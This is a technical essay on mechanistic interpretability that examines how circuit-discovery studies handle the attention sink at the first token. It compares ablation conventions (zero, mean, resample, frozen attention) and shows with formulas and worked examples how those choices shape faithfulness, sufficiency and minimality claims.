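*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B infers a task from examples in its prompt. One prompt lists three countries with their capitals and ends with Germany, so the model should answer "Berlin". A tab separates each country from its capital, and a line break separates the pairs.

They looked for a circuit made of positions and the attention connections (edges) between them. To ablate the edge from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values at A with those from a corrupted prompt, but only where the queries at B use them. They did this in every layer and head at once. The corrupted prompt keeps the tabs and line breaks but replaces each country and capital with random words that have the same number of tokens.

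The first rule an appendix gives for the remaining edges is "Edges involving bos/eos/pad tokens are always ablated". Taken literally, this suggests that Gemma performed the tasks without its attention sink. That would be surprising, since zeroing this model's massive activations raises its perplexity more than tenfold.

The corrupted prompt is much more likely to begin with the same BOS token. Bakalova and colleagues never state this, but it follows from their set-up unless their code tokenizes the two prompts differently. One of their token types is BOS, and the corrupted prompts change only the example words and the final query. The two prompts also have the same length, so BOS lands in the same column in both even if the software pads them on the left.

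In that case, the ablation replaces the sink's keys and values with identical copies. Let $C$ be the later positions whose edges into position $i$ the circuit keeps, and let primes mark keys, values and scores that come from the corrupted prompt. All other positions in the sums below are also later than position 0. The weighted sum for one head is then

$$\frac{e^{s'_{i0}}\,v'_0+\sum_{j\in C} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j+\sum_{j\notin C} e^{s'_{ij}}\,v'_j}{e^{s'_{i0}}+\sum_{j\in C} e^{s_{ij}}+\sum_{j\notin C} e^{s'_{ij}}}$$

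With a shared BOS, $k'_0 = k_0$ and $v'_0 = v_0$ in every layer, so $s'_{i0} = s_{i0}$ and ablation doesn't change the terms for position 0. BOS can still receive a different share of the attention, because the keys at other positions change. If the random words attract less attention than real examples, most of the difference will go to BOS, and the head will become inactive in the usual way.

Every circuit in the table below therefore had a working attention sink. The table shows accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In the parallel circuit, each example's output can attend only to its own input, and the final position collects the outputs and the query. For every task except copying, the chosen circuit adds edges between examples.

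| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | 90% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Capitalizing a word | 99% | 55% | 97% | 97% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | 95% |

The main conclusion doesn't depend on BOS. On two of the tasks, the parallel circuit falls far short of the full model, and adding edges between examples closes most of the gap. Both circuits have the same sink, so the sink can't explain the difference. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The experiments never removed BOS, so the table doesn't show whether Gemma can do these tasks without it.

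The same issue led to an apparent disagreement with earlier work about the separators. According to Bakalova and colleagues, Cho and colleagues found that zeroing the edges into and out of the separators within examples hurt performance, and concluded that the separators carry information about the inputs. Bakalova and colleagues instead replaced the edges of all but the last separator with corrupted versions, and accuracy fell by at most 8 points with ten examples. They suggest that the zeroed edges may have carried only the fact that the prompt follows a template, which their corrupted prompts preserve. They also caution that the two studies used different separators.

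But a separator can carry more than that because it comes after other words. In one experiment, seven of the ten examples were verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same as the present, so the prompt was ambiguous between copying and changing tense. With these examples, ablating the separator edges reduced accuracy from 95% to 85%. The choice of examples couldn't produce such an effect at BOS, because BOS comes before all of them.

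The next stage of the study narrows the circuits down to individual heads. It repeatedly takes the 20% of remaining heads with the lowest estimated importance and replaces their outputs with those from the corrupted prompt. The list of positions for this step leaves out BOS, so the heads' outputs there don't change. The final stage prunes single edges and does include a node for BOS, together with end and padding tokens. An edge's score is proportional to the difference in activations between the two prompts, which is zero at BOS. The method would therefore remove the BOS edges early, without changing the model's behaviour, and they wouldn't appear in the finished circuit.

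### Leaving position 0 out of the set of components

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) presents a circuit for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small and specifies which heads matter at which positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay et al., 2025) lists the five positions used in that circuit: the name that is the answer, the two mentions of the other name, the token after the first of those mentions, and the end of the prompt. Position 0 isn't among them, so the circuit includes no heads there and the evaluation ablates them all.

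According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit on test sentences from 15 templates. They replaced each head outside the circuit with its mean at the same token position. They computed these means over sentences with three unrelated names, using around seven for each template. For the template "Then, Scott and Jeremy went to the hospital. Jeremy gave a snack to", one of these sentences might begin "Then, Michael and Anderson" and have Rachel give the snack.

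All sentences from this template begin with "Then", so the template's mean at position 0 equals the original activation, and ablating the heads there has no effect. This holds with or without a BOS token, which Miller and colleagues don't mention in their description. Ablation at position 0 would have an effect only if the template began with a name.

Averaging over all 15 templates instead would mix different first words at position 0, and names with verbs and commas at later positions. The effect at position 0 would probably be small, because GPT-2 produces massive activations there whatever the word is. At later positions, the mean would no longer preserve the sentence's grammar.

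Even zero ablation might have preserved the sink in this study, because Wang and colleagues treated only attention heads as components and left the MLPs running. In GPT-2, the first MLP creates the massive activations at position 0, mainly from the vector for that position. Zeroing the heads' outputs there doesn't stop the MLP from doing this, so most of the sink would probably survive. Zero ablation could remove the sink in a circuit study that also ablates MLPs.

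"Leaving position 0 out" can thus mean two opposite things. Wang and colleagues ablate position 0 because they leave it out of the circuit, while Bakalova and colleagues let it run normally because they leave it out of the list of heads they might prune. The outcome is the same in these two studies only because the replacement activation happens to equal the original.

### Holding the first position at its clean value

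Li and Janson state that they never replace position 0 in zero, mean or optimal ablation. In Geva and colleagues' second set of knockouts, every position could still attend to position 0. Readers can see from both papers that these choices leave the sink's keys and values unchanged.

Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in 2025, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library that builds them. The method uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features, which researchers can often interpret. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the transcoders' errors and the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

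To compute these effects exactly, the method freezes the attention patterns and the normalization scales at their values in the original run. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the earlier nodes. Take a feature at position 0 with activation $z$ that writes in direction $d$, and a feature at a later position $i$ that reads direction $u$. Leaving out the normalization at position $i$, the effect of one on the other through a single head is

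$$z\,\frac{A_{i0}}{\sigma_0}\; u^\top W_O W_V\, d$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the factor by which normalization divides the vector at position 0. Massive activations make $\sigma_0$ very large (roughly a hundred in GPT-2's middle layers). Most features at position 0 should therefore have weak edges to later positions, except those that write into the massive coordinates.

The attention weight $A_{i0}$ is a constant in this formula, so an attribution graph can show what a head copies from BOS, but not that the sink keeps attention away from other words. If we set the features behind the massive activations to zero and kept everything else frozen, the model would lose the constant it copies from the sink, but its attention wouldn't change. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge more generally that these circuits often miss features relevant to attention. Their library offers several ways to run an intervention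 after building the graph, and the result of an edit at position 0 depends heavily on whether the chosen method recomputes the attention patterns.

It is unclear whether the *circuit-tracer* library has a special rule for position 0. Its PyPI page describes attribution as covering every non-zero feature, error node and input token, and mentions no exception. Hanna and colleagues' description of the attribution step doesn't mention one either. The code could still contain such a rule, which a user can test by looking for feature nodes at position 0 in a finished graph.

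The library builds on TransformerLens by default, so it probably adds BOS to text, but its own tokenization code may not always follow that default. Whether BOS is present affects which word an intervention edits. Hanna and colleagues give an example that sets a feature at position 3 to 5 on a prompt that begins "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". If each word and the colon are single tokens, position 3 is "Michael" with BOS and "Jordan" without it.

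Sparse feature circuits are an earlier method that also works with features, usually from sparse autoencoders. Hanna and colleagues explain that each feature's weight in such a circuit measures how performance would change if the feature were zero. Early work measured this change by setting one active feature to zero in each run of the model. Marks and colleagues later estimated it from gradients.

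Zero is a much more natural value for a feature than for a raw activation, because most features are zero on most tokens. A feature that reconstructs the massive activations would be an exception, because it would be active at position 0 on every prompt. Setting it to zero there would nearly zero the massive activations themselves. Hanna and colleagues don't mention in their summary of this work how the studies treat position 0, so a reader would have to check each study's code.

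### Merging all positions

Automatic methods often treat an edge between two components as a single object across all positions. Automated circuit discovery, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards through the network and replaces the value of one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. It does this at every position at once, so the researcher never decides what to do about position 0. The method removes edges whose replacement makes little difference.

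Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects with gradients. Syed and colleagues, who proposed it, add the estimates over all positions. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the total is

$$\sum_{p}\big(z'_{u,p}-z_{u,p}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{v,p}M$$

where $z_{u,p}$ and $z'_{u,p}$ are the outputs of $u$ at position $p$ on the two prompts, and $\nabla_{v,p}M$ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the input of $v$. When the prompts share their first token, the term for position 0 is zero, so the sink has no influence on which edges the method selects. When the first tokens differ, the sum includes a term for position 0, and the finished circuit gives no hint of how large it was.

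Researchers merge positions in the same way when they test the circuit, ablating edges outside it at every position, including position 0. Replacement values from a corrupted prompt with the same first token leave the attention sink intact, but zeros or a pooled mean might not. The circuit diagram would look the same in all of these cases.

Haklay and colleagues found that adding over positions also distorts the ranking of edges. An edge with a strong positive effect at one position and a strong negative effect at another can have a total near zero, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is crucial at a single position. They measured both problems on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges in two ways and comparing the top 1%. When they let effects cancel across positions, 17.1% of the top edges changed. When they ranked edges by the largest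 effect at any position instead of the sum, 17.5% changed. Using the same ranking method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4% of the top edges.

Their alternative scores edges separately at each position. It connects a head at position $t$ to every position $t'$ up to and including $t$ by three edges (key, value and query), so position 0 is part of the graph. If both prompts start with the same token, position 0's key and value edges score zero, as usual.

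The query edge can have a nonzero score. To evaluate it, the method takes the query from the other prompt but uses it only in the attention score with position $t'$. For position 0, this changes the attention score from $q_t \cdot k_0$ to $q'_t \cdot k_0$, which can shift a head's attention away from the sink.

A circuit found with this method could thus contain an edge to BOS even though BOS is identical in the two prompts. Such an edge would mean that the behaviour depends on whether the head attends to BOS as an attention sink.

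To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence, and treat each span as one position. The spans cover the whole prompt, so the first token always belongs to one. If it shares a span with other words, they have to be kept or ablated together. Giving the first token its own span would be sensible when it is an attention sink.

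### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated token positions separately. Three specified positions throughout, and three treated all positions alike. The seventh, on a circuit for completing Python documentation, used specific positions to find the circuit but not to test it.

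Miller and colleagues then retested the John and Mary circuit with different choices. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains when only the circuit works normally, which Wang and colleagues had reported as 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher; the median is well over 100% with specific positions |
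| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Faithfulness means matching the model, so such a score isn't a success. It is particularly awkward here because testing edges at specific positions most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The drop from resampling was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges.

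The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic, but it can affect the result as much as the ablation does. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 89%, while the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 138%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. Some were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average while failing on many individual sentences.

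The choice of replacement mattered even more for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% for both the ablated model and the circuit, because resampling had inserted a specific wrong answer. They note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

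The sink probably has little to do with any of these shifts. In the John and Mary experiments, the corrupted sentences use the same templates as the originals, so resampling changes nothing at position 0 when the template begins with a fixed word. Mean ablation should change little or nothing there, depending on whether the mean is taken across templates. In the sports example, the two prompts share a sentence about Tiger Woods before the athlete's name, so position 0 is the same in both. Miller and colleagues focused on mean and resample ablation, so their results don't show how much faithfulness would change if the sink were zeroed.

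Conmy and colleagues checked their method on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known, one of which computes the proportion of characters that are "x". They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but searched for it with resample ablation, under which edges that carry only a constant aren't needed. None of the three search algorithms they tried fully recovered the correct edges. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, and all three then recovered it perfectly. An edge from a shared BOS token also carries a constant, so a benchmark for circuits in a real language model could contain the same mismatch.

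Haklay and colleagues' comparison of rankings supports the point about positions, although it is not a replication of this work. They kept the type of ablation fixed and changed only how they combined positions, and this replaced about a sixth of the top-ranked edges.

### The conventions side by side

| Convention | Replacement at position 0 | What keeps its original value | What the reader learns | Example |
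|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put BOS before every prompt | None | Everything, until a separate ablation | Often nothing, if it is a software default | TransformerLens |
| Leave position 0 out of the circuit | Head outputs become their template mean | The sink, if the template has a fixed first word | The positions inside the circuit | Wang and colleagues |
| Never replace position 0 | None | All activations there | An explicit rule | Li and Janson |
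| Freeze attention and normalization | None while building the graph | Attention weights and normalization scales | The frozen parts; no stated rule for position 0 | Hanna and colleagues |
| Ablate BOS from a corrupted prompt | Keys and values become identical copies | The sink, if both prompts share BOS | That BOS edges are "always ablated" | Bakalova and colleagues |
| Merge all positions | Whatever the method uses everywhere else | The sink, if corrupted prompts share the first token | Edges without positions | Conmy and colleagues |

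## What causal conclusions take for granted

Resample ablation patches in activations from another prompt, so its score at position 0 measures only whether the position carries information that differs between the prompts. When both prompts begin with the same token, the position never carries such information, but the model often depends on it anyway. A circuit that passes this test may therefore work only while the attention sink is also working, and few studies state that condition.

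### Carrying information and being needed

One researcher encountered this difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using prompts that asked the model to repeat a word such as "cat". When the researcher zeroed the heads in layer 22 one at a time, head 2 had the largest effect on the logit for the word, and it put about 90% of its attention on the first token. The first token could not have held the word or an instruction to print it, even though this result suggested that it did, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. As expected, the first token's vector was the same in both prompts. The researcher concluded that later layers probably rely on a constant from the sink, and suggested checking where the other 10% of the head's attention goes.

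In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call a set of activations a cut if those activations, together with whatever both runs share, determine the output. All positions of one layer form a cut, so copying them from another prompt changes the output exactly as much as swapping the whole prompt. If both prompts begin with BOS, both runs share position 0, so it carries none of the difference between them. Positions 1 onwards then form a cut by themselves, and patching them transfers the entire difference. This holds even in LLaMA2-13B, where zeroing two numbers at position 0 ruins the model's predictions.

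Methods that learn which part of an activation to patch also have no effect at a shared BOS token. They replace a vector $h$ with $h + PP^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs' activations and $P$ is a learned matrix. $\Delta$ is zero at a shared BOS token, so every choice of $P$ leaves $h$ unchanged.

A head's weighted sum, $a\,v_0 + (1-a)\,m$, shows how a position can carry nothing and still be needed. With a fixed BOS token, the sink's value $v_0$ and key $k_0$ are the same on every prompt. Its share of the attention, $a$, is not, and neither is $m$, the average of what the head fetches from other positions. Fu and colleagues, who treat $1-a$ as a gate, show that in an ordinary softmax it equals

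$$1-a = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\ge 1} e^{s_j} - s_0\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $s_j$ the score of position $j$. The sink provides a level that the other positions have to beat, and the head's query affects both sides of the comparison.

Suppose $v_0$ is zero and the head fetches the same $m$ on two prompts, but the sink gets 90% of the attention on one prompt and 20% on the other. The output rises from $0.1\,m$ to $0.8\,m$. The sink's key and value are the same on both prompts, so patching $k_0$ or $v_0$ from one to the other changes nothing, while patching the query can reproduce the whole eightfold increase. The effect still depends on the sink, in the way that a flame depends on oxygen when somebody strikes a match in one of two rooms full of air. The match couldn't burn without oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why only one room has a flame.

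An intervention can also change both properties together. When Zhu and colleagues let BOS attend to the prompt, it gained information and received less attention. An effect from patching BOS in that modified model could come from either change.

### Sufficient and minimal circuits

Whether a circuit tests as sufficient depends heavily on what replaces the activations outside it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the task of copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. With replacement activations from a corrupted prompt, accuracy averaged 88% to 96% in the four larger models. With per-position means, it was 14% to 68% across the five models, and with zeros it was below 1% in the three largest.

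Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse under zero ablation to the number of edges they cut, 71% to 95% of the total, which pushes activations outside their normal range. A broken attention sink may also contribute, because cutting the edges that carry massive activations to later heads would remove those activations from the heads' keys. But the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the other damage.

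*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar dependence for circuits that complete Python documentation. It found the circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation instead, one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and another in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper notes that the number of edges in a circuit doesn't imply that the circuit works when all other activity is zero. If a circuit was found by resampling with a shared BOS token, we can claim only that it is sufficient given a working sink and whatever else the two prompts have in common.

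Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, raises the same issue about ordinary heads. Gemma-2-2B had to infer a pattern such as ABA from examples made of arbitrary tokens. It scored 17% with one example and 99% with ten. Patching the circuit's heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy to 88%. Wessel suggests that early heads that support both of the task's rules probably account for the remaining gap, because a search that contrasts the rules finds only components that distinguish between them. That search would miss the sink at a shared BOS token for the same reason, but the sink can't explain the gap because it was present in both runs.

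Claims that a circuit is minimal depend even more on the convention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task needs eight components that process the names in a sentence and five that create the sink. Resampling would give a minimal circuit of eight components, because the other five make the same contribution at position 0 on both prompts. Zero ablation would give a minimal circuit of thirteen. Neither count is wrong, since resampling tests which components matter to the difference between the prompts and zero ablation tests which ones the task needs at all.

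Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit studies typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible circuit. This caution is sensible even when the convention is fixed. *Circuit Condensation* tried every subset of each circuit that was small enough to search this way, and for sentences like the one about John and Mary, five of the seven circuits had a smaller subset that worked as well.

### Components that look unimportant

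A dormant attention head, which attends mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token, contributes little on the current prompt, so ablating it has little effect there. It may still matter on other prompts. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of a Llama model that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub code. Removing it has no effect on performance in some contexts and causes large drops in others. Researchers who tested it only on prose would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need it.

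An average can hide a head that is active on only a few tokens. Fu and colleagues score a head's importance by its average gate, $1-a$, over many tokens. A head with a gate of 1 on 3% of tokens and 0.02 on the rest averages 0.049. A head whose gate is always 0.049 gets the same score, although it does little on any token. The distribution of gate values would distinguish the two heads.

The attention pattern is also only part of the evidence that a head is idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines an inactive head as one whose output can be zeroed, and identifies candidates using several measures, including the length of the first token's value vector and of the head's output. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that the first token is the main target of 43% to 78% of all heads in three models with about 1 billion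 active parameters. Treating all of these heads as idle would rule out a large share of each model's heads.

Makou and colleagues tested such heads more directly. They removed from their circuits every edge they classed as part of the BOS sink, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen edges.

| Model | Full circuit | BOS-sink edges removed | Random edges removed |
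|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 89.9% | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.0% | 76.7% | 3.4% |

The BOS-sink edges matter less than typical edges in these circuits, but removing them still lowers accuracy. Makou and colleagues think these edges suppress competing attention signals. If the edges were removed by resampling and the first token was the same in both prompts, the lost accuracy must come from something that varied, such as the size of the gate or the content that the heads fetched with the rest of their attention. It can't come from a constant that the heads copied from the first token.

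Other components can also determine whether a head looks important. In Pythia 1B, Xu mean-ablated heads that attend to the name that is the answer, and accuracy on the John and Mary task rose by 7 points. Ablating heads that attend to the other name lowered it by 33 points. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. The first group seemed slightly harmful on its own, but ablating it lowered accuracy by about 20 points when the second group was already ablated. The sink is another condition that can determine whether a component looks important. Most studies never vary it, so they can't detect a component that matters only when the sink is weak.

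### Comparing two circuits

Circuits with different edges can do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from prompts with rarer or more common tokens. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, when they compared circuits for different token frequencies, on average only 37% of the edges found in at least one of the two circuits were in both. Even when they repeated the search at the same frequency, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. Yet the circuits from repeated runs worked almost equally well on one another's prompts.

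They did find a small advantage for circuits on the frequency they came from, of 0.016 to 0.029 accuracy points under resample ablation. It was no longer statistically significant under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. (Zero ablation had already destroyed most of the accuracy in the larger models, so there was little left to compare.)

Circuits can also differ because studies treat position 0 differently, even when the mechanism is the same. If one study resamples with a shared BOS token and another replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros, the second study's circuit may need extra edges to build the sink. It would then be larger even if the model solves both tasks in the same way. *Circuit Condensation* avoids this by using one convention for every circuit whose size it compares. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead keeps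 a set of heads fixed and measures its effect by removal and by patching in both directions, which shows how much the effect depends on the replacement.

### The empty baseline in a faithfulness score

Many studies report faithfulness as a percentage of the distance between an empty circuit and the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{empty}}{\text{full} - \text{empty}}$$

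where "empty" is the result after mean-ablating every component in the graph. The sink can survive in this baseline or not, depending on the mean and on which components the graph includes.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the sink matters. Suppose the full model gives the right answer an average log-probability of −0.5. An empty circuit with a working sink scores −3.5, because the model can no longer identify the right name but still predicts something plausible. Without a sink it scores −10.5, which is close to uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens.

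| What still works | Log-probability | Faithfulness, baseline keeps the sink | Faithfulness, baseline destroys the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit A and the sink | −1.5 | 67% | 90% |
| Circuit B and the sink | −2.5 | 33% | 80% |
| The sink alone | −3.5 | 0% | 70% |
| Nothing | −10.5 | −233% | 0% |

With the destroyed baseline, a circuit containing only the sink is 70% faithful, although it can't choose between the names. Circuit A behaves the same in both columns, but its score rises from 67% to 90%.

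The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{full} - \text{circuit}}{\text{full} - \text{empty}}$$

A lower baseline makes the denominator larger, so every remaining error is a smaller fraction of it. Circuits A and B keep the same order when both are scored against the same baseline, but comparisons between studies can be misleading. If one study scores circuit B against the destroyed baseline and another scores circuit A against the intact one, B gets 80% and A gets 67%, even though A is closer to the full model.

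The same baseline affects completeness, which researchers measure by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. The score uses the same normalization, and a perfect circuit should score 0. If ablating circuit A gives a log-probability of −3.0, its completeness score is 17% when the baseline leaves the sink intact and 75% when the baseline destroys it. Destroying the sink in the baseline therefore makes a circuit look both more faithful and less complete.

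The order of the circuits can change if the ablation also destroys the sink in the runs being scored, because circuit A might keep part of the sink while B does not. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows a related problem for methods that rate the importance of each part of an input. How these methods rank against each other depends on what replaces the removed parts. In that setting the replacement enters every scored run, so it can change more than the denominator.

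The baseline and the circuit run don't always ablate the same components. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits of MLP neurons for arithmetic. Its empty baseline mean-ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, while its circuit run ablates only the neurons from layer 16 onward that are outside the circuit. A circuit with no neurons would still keep far more of the model than the baseline does, so it would probably score above zero. The means come from matching positions in other prompts, so a sink at a shared first token should survive in both runs, but the score still credits the circuit's neurons with work done by the heads and the early layers.

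### The case for keeping the sink

If a model answers "John" to one sentence and "Mary" to another, nothing that is identical in both runs can explain the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching finds components that process which leader it is. It misses those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require them equally. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an advantage, since researchers can choose what to vary and hold the rest fixed.

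Destroying the sink also puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use. A model that can no longer predict text fails at the John and Mary task along with everything else, so this failure is very weak evidence about how the model handles names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but repeats them with mean ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value.

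Li and Janson provide some evidence that zero ablation can mislead even when position 0 stays intact. For each component of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, they compared several ablations with resampling from a prompt that differs only in its names. The rank correlation between the resulting measures of component importance was 0.907 for the optimal constant, about 0.83 for means and ordinary resampling, and 0.590 for zeros. The methods that disturb the model less mostly rank the components similarly, while zero ablation ranks them differently.

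Harsh ablations are reasonable as strict tests of sufficiency. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than they help. A circuit that still works is therefore unlikely to owe its success to them. In tests of necessity, however, abnormal activations can produce false positives, because any harm counts as evidence that the ablated component was important. For example, zeroing the sink would make position 0 look essential to every behaviour the model has.

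It makes sense to keep the attention sink when explaining a difference between two prompts. Listing the same position in every circuit diagram would add nothing, as would listing normalization.

### What this leaves out

The convention's weakness is that its results are conditional. A circuit that works with a BOS token may fail without one, or in a long text where a sliding window hides the first position. Readers can't anticipate this if the paper doesn't mention the condition. Even a careful description can mislead. The rule that BOS edges are "always ablated", for example, almost certainly left the sink intact. The condition can also change the size of an effect. In one knockout experiment, leaving position 0 open reduced the largest drop from 60% to 40%.

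Researchers also disagree about what mean and resample ablation estimate. Write the model's output as $f(x, y)$, where $x$ stands for the circuit's activations and $y$ for all the others. On one view, both methods use little compute to estimate the average of $f(x, y)$ over the values of $y$ from many prompts. Resampling evaluates $f$ at one of these values, and mean ablation evaluates it at their average. Others object that a single corrupted prompt pushes the model towards that prompt's answer, so resampling does something different from taking an average. A third view is that the choice of ablation should depend on the research question. On this view, someone who wants to know how to build the behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation, because the explanation then has to include every constant.

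When all prompts share BOS, the part of $y$ at position 0 is the same for every prompt. Mean and resample ablation therefore both estimate what the circuit does in a model with a working sink, not in a model without one. The circuit must include the sink only if the question is what it takes to build the behaviour from scratch.

The sink does affect how far apart the two estimates are. In the earlier example, a toy head can attend only to the sink or a name. If its query comes from outside the circuit, the name's score might be 5 below the sink's on half the prompts (0.7% of the attention) and 3 above on the other half (95.3%). Over many resampled queries, the name then gets 48% of the attention on average. The mean query puts the name's score 1 below the sink's, which gives the name only 27%. The keys and values are fixed, so the whole gap comes from the competition between the name and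 the sink.

Attribution graphs keep even more of the model fixed, because they freeze the attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, the prompt describes a visit to Aunt Sally, and Claude 3.5 Haiku must complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". With attention frozen, the graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to it.

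Their remedy is to break down the attention score itself. Writing the vectors at the querying position and the attended one as sums of interpretable features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. At a fixed BOS token the attended side never changes. If $x_0$ is the vector there and the feature with activation $z_f$ writes in direction $d_f$, then, leaving out normalization and position encodings,

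$$s_0 \propto \sum_f z_f\; d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_0 + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each feature therefore makes a fixed contribution to each head's attention score for the sink. Kamath and colleagues don't apply their method to this position, but it would let a researcher list the features that make a head largely inactive by increasing its attention to the sink, and those that make it active by reducing that attention.

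This wouldn't fully explain the attention weights, which also depend on the scores of the competing positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else, which is much of what one would want to know about a head that usually attends to BOS.

### Checks that separate the readings

The most direct check is to test the circuit with position 0 intact and with it ablated, and also to ablate position 0 in the otherwise intact model.

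| Circuit, position 0 intact | Circuit, position 0 ablated | Full model, position 0 ablated | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The behaviour doesn't need position 0 |
| Works | Fails | Works | The circuit needs position 0, but the full model can compensate |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The whole model needs position 0 |
| Fails | Fails | Either | The circuit lacks something else |

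The third row is expected in LLaMA2-13B and isn't evidence against the circuit. The first row needs a plot of the attention after the ablation, because some models may rebuild the sink in later layers.

Replacing the position's value vector with a constant tests whether the model uses anything besides that constant. If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, the average equals the original value, so the constant has to be something else, such as zero. If prompts start with different words, using an average over many first words tests whether the choice of word matters. In either case, the attention weights should stay unchanged. In their vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues also zero the value of a token that isn't a sink, which is a useful control. They also look at the shape of the head's output. If a sink with a normal-sized value dominates the attention, the outputs at different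 positions are nearly multiples of one vector.

Queries and values need separate patches because they can have opposite effects. In another invented example, $v_0$ is zero and the head contributes $(1-a)\,m$ to the right answer, where $m$ is now a single number. The clean prompt has $a = 0.2$ and $m = 10$, and the corrupted prompt has $a = 0.9$ and $m = -10$.

| Patched into the clean run | $a$ | $m$ | Contribution | Change |
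|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Query | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | −7 |
| Values of the other positions | 0.2 | −10 | −8 | −16 |
| Both | 0.9 | −10 | −1 | −9 |

Patching the values alone has a larger effect than patching both, because the corrupted query would have sent the head to the sink and muted the wrong content. A researcher who patched only the whole head would see −9 and miss this interaction. (In a real head, the query also affects how attention divides among the other positions, so $m$ would change too.)

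The same separation is possible for patches elsewhere in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz run a patch normally, then again with every later attention pattern frozen at its original values. Any part of the effect that disappears in the second run came from changing where heads attend. They found that patching learned directions often changed the output more than patching the whole activation, sometimes at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. This excess came mostly through attention. An effect at some position therefore doesn't prove that the position normally supplies the answer, because the patch may have changed how much later heads attend there.

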